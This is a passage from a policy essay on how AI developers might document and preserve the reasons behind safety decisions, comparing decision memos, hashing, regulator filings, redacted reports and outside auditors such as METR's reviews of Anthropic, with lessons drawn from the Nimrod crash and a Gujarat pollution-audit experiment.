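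A hash proves that a memo hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the memo is honest. The sparse memo, the candid one and a false one would all hash equally well. The hash log does make a missing record obvious, because the hospital's lawyers can see from an entry with no matching file that a memo once existed.

Hashing may be more useful for drafts than for final memos, because software can seal every night's version without anyone deciding what to include. If Monday's draft named a rival, the sealed version would still name it even if someone deleted the name on Tuesday. OpenAI could have sealed the comments on its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. When critics questioned the "intended meaning" of a clause the following February, it could then have proved that the comments were genuine, assuming it was willing to show them.

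A court can still order a memo disclosed after the company has sealed it or given it to an outsider. The hospital can demand any document the company has a legal right to get back, and it can subpoena the outsider directly. In 2001 Boston College began recording interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, promising to keep each one sealed until the speaker died. Ten years later US prosecutors subpoenaed recordings on behalf of British police investigating a 1972 murder. The courts narrowed the demand but made the college hand over some of the recordings.

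### Filing reasons with a regulator

The company could send the memo to a regulator in confidence on the day of the decision. This establishes the memo's date as well as a hash does, and it also shows the reasons to someone with power over the company.

SB 53 creates a channel like this for other documents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The office must limit access to staff who need to know. The rule wouldn't cover the threshold memo, which concerns a release to customers. Even if the memo concerned internal use, the developer could leave the reasons for its decision out of the summary.

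An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further. According to LegiPlex, it would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, and give the attorney general access to it. The governor vetoed it in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). Even under SB 1047, the record would have shown that the 20% limit was removed on March 1, but not necessarily why.

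Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and give them to the EU's AI Office when it asks. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in what they receive, but that wouldn't stop a US judge from ordering the company to produce its own copy.

US banking law offers a better model for privileged material. Since 2006, banks have been able to show federal examiners their lawyers' advice without losing the privilege against anyone else, but AI developers have no such statute. The hospital would lose little under a similar law for AI, because it couldn't have obtained the advice anyway.

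### Redacted versions and the full text

A company that redacts a document published under SB 53 must keep the full text for five years and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. Embarrassment is not a permitted ground for redaction. A developer might still argue that its launch plans are a trade secret, and so lawfully remove any mention of them from the public version.

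Keeping the full text for five years may not be long enough. If a company publishes a document in 2026 and sells the model until 2030, it can destroy the full text in 2031, a year after customers stop using the model. Under SB 1047, the five years would have started only when the developer withdrew the model, so the company would have had to keep the text until 2035.

A published report can be candid despite the redactions. Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document for security specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose, "if we presume they are not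 silently omitting the worst of it".

A reader of the public version can't check that presumption. In this case an outsider had also read the private version, and the two differed on an important point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence left out this uncertainty, though it was arguably true as a best guess, much as the invented company's paragraph about noise was true.

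### METR's work inside Anthropic

The outsider was METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR had been working there since August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

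Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from what METR published, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR used that right to report how much Anthropic had removed, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

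This arrangement is much better than ordinary redaction because someone outside the company has read the redacted text and can warn readers when a redaction matters. METR has done similar work since at least the 2025 pilot risk report, for which it received drafts with and without redactions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its March 2026 review of another Anthropic report also covered the redactions (METR, 2026). But in a review of the February 2026 risk report, METR said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to exclude the non-public evidence the report relied on.

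METR found problems through its access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. One leading indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, by METR's calculation, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have redacted the evidence for this criticism, but METR was able to publish it.

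METR's review of the February report shows more clearly why somebody should check reasons as well as conclusions. Anthropic had argued that the risk from models automating research was very low, partly on the basis of a survey of its own staff. In its executive summary, METR (2026) said that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. An auditor who checked only the conclusion would have missed the flaws in the survey.

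The public still can't check METR's work. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeated the company's concern about helping competitors and accepted that withholding the redacted material made METR's work hard to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11, pointing out that objections to publishing the material don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private.

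Byrne has the stronger side of that argument if the committee can really keep a secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company. Anthropic says it is worried about competitors, and a court could issue a protective order to keep them from seeing the hospital's copy of a document. We therefore can't tell from the redactions whether Anthropic would resist a similar demand from somebody it had injured.

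Outside custody also gives attackers another place to steal records from. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March, and in May had tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. An auditor could avoid some of this risk by reading the threshold memo at the company's offices and keeping only its hash.

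### How the designs compare

| Design | Captures reasons and dissent | Fixes them in time | Reaches a challenger | After a legal demand | Injured person's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision memo written before the outcome | Yes, if staff dare | Only if nobody edits it | Colleagues | Company must produce it | Intact |
| Separate legal advice | Legal doubts only | Usually | Lawyers and a few managers | Usually protected | Mostly intact, if the facts are also elsewhere |
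| Signed dissent with a reply | Good on dissent, weaker on motive | Yes | Somebody who can stop the release | Company must produce it | Stronger |
| Hashed copy held outside | No effect | Best of all | Nobody, by itself | Obtainable, and changes show | Stronger |
| Confidential filing with a regulator | Only what the rules ask for | Yes | The regulator | Company's own copy stays obtainable | Intact |
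| Outside auditor | Can find omissions | Only if the auditor arrives early | Yes, but often without power | Auditor's notes also obtainable | Intact |
| Redacted public version | Weak on motive | From the date of publication | Anyone | Full text obtainable while it exists | Stronger, because victims know what to ask for |

No single design does all five jobs. The cheapest good combination is probably the honest memo, a signed dissent with a reply, and a hash sent to an auditor who may read the memo at any time. It would take the manager an afternoon and cost the company almost nothing. Its main benefit is that the auditor could notice silence more easily. The company would still have a financial reason to prefer silence, because the hospital could still get everything except the legal advice.

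### Staff will write for the auditor

If the manager knows that an auditor will read the memo, the manager will write to impress the auditor too. The research on accountability suggests that the memo will be longer and more balanced but may still leave out the rival. Adding more required fields would not help much.

A better remedy is to have the auditor choose some decisions at random and compare each memo with the drafts, the chat messages and what the people involved remember. Suppose a company makes 40 safety decisions a year and leaves the main reason out of 4 of the memos. An auditor who examines 10 at random has a 70% chance of picking at least one of the 4. If the auditor recognizes an omission only half the time, the chance of catching one falls to about 42%, which is still high enough to worry a manager whose name is on the memo.

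The auditor needs the original messages, so the design fails at a company that deletes its chats after a day. Reading everyone's messages would also lead people to make phone calls instead. Checking only a few decisions, after warning staff that this might happen, seems a reasonable compromise, but nobody has tested it at an AI developer.

### The Nimrod safety case

Writing a required document can become a routine that nobody thinks about. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the design for decades.

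Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, a document meant to identify the aircraft's dangers and show that the risks were acceptable. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government asked to review the disaster, reported in 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. A representative of QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without having read the reports.

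The Nimrod crash is the strongest evidence against relying on templates. The aircraft's safety case was required, had an outside reviewer and was signed, but it missed the danger that killed the crew. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand rather than abandoning them, and having the people who operate the aircraft do more of the work.

The threshold memo is short enough to pass that test, but its dissent section could also become a formality. If 40 memos in a row record no dissent, either everyone agreed each time or people have stopped using the section. The auditor can find out which by asking the evaluators. A signature would also mean more if the reviewer had to write one sentence about what would have changed his or her mind, which is hard to do without reading the memo.

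### Can the reviewer stay independent?

An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill may go easy on it. In METR's pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the need for good working relationships also affected smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. The companies could not veto the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

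Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR had too few staff, Anthropic could revoke its authority at will, and social ties would disqualify some of its people under the rules for accountants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Two months later METR published its criticism of the August risk report, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But Gyges's point about authority stands, because METR could tell the public that Anthropic had withheld most of the key evidence but could not make the company release it.

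The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. A second inspector can remeasure a smokestack's pollution but not a manager's motive, so random rechecking would work better on the test scores and dates in a memo than on its reasons.

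In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The companies may therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Those conditions still let a company choose its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason not to ask what happened to Monday's draft.
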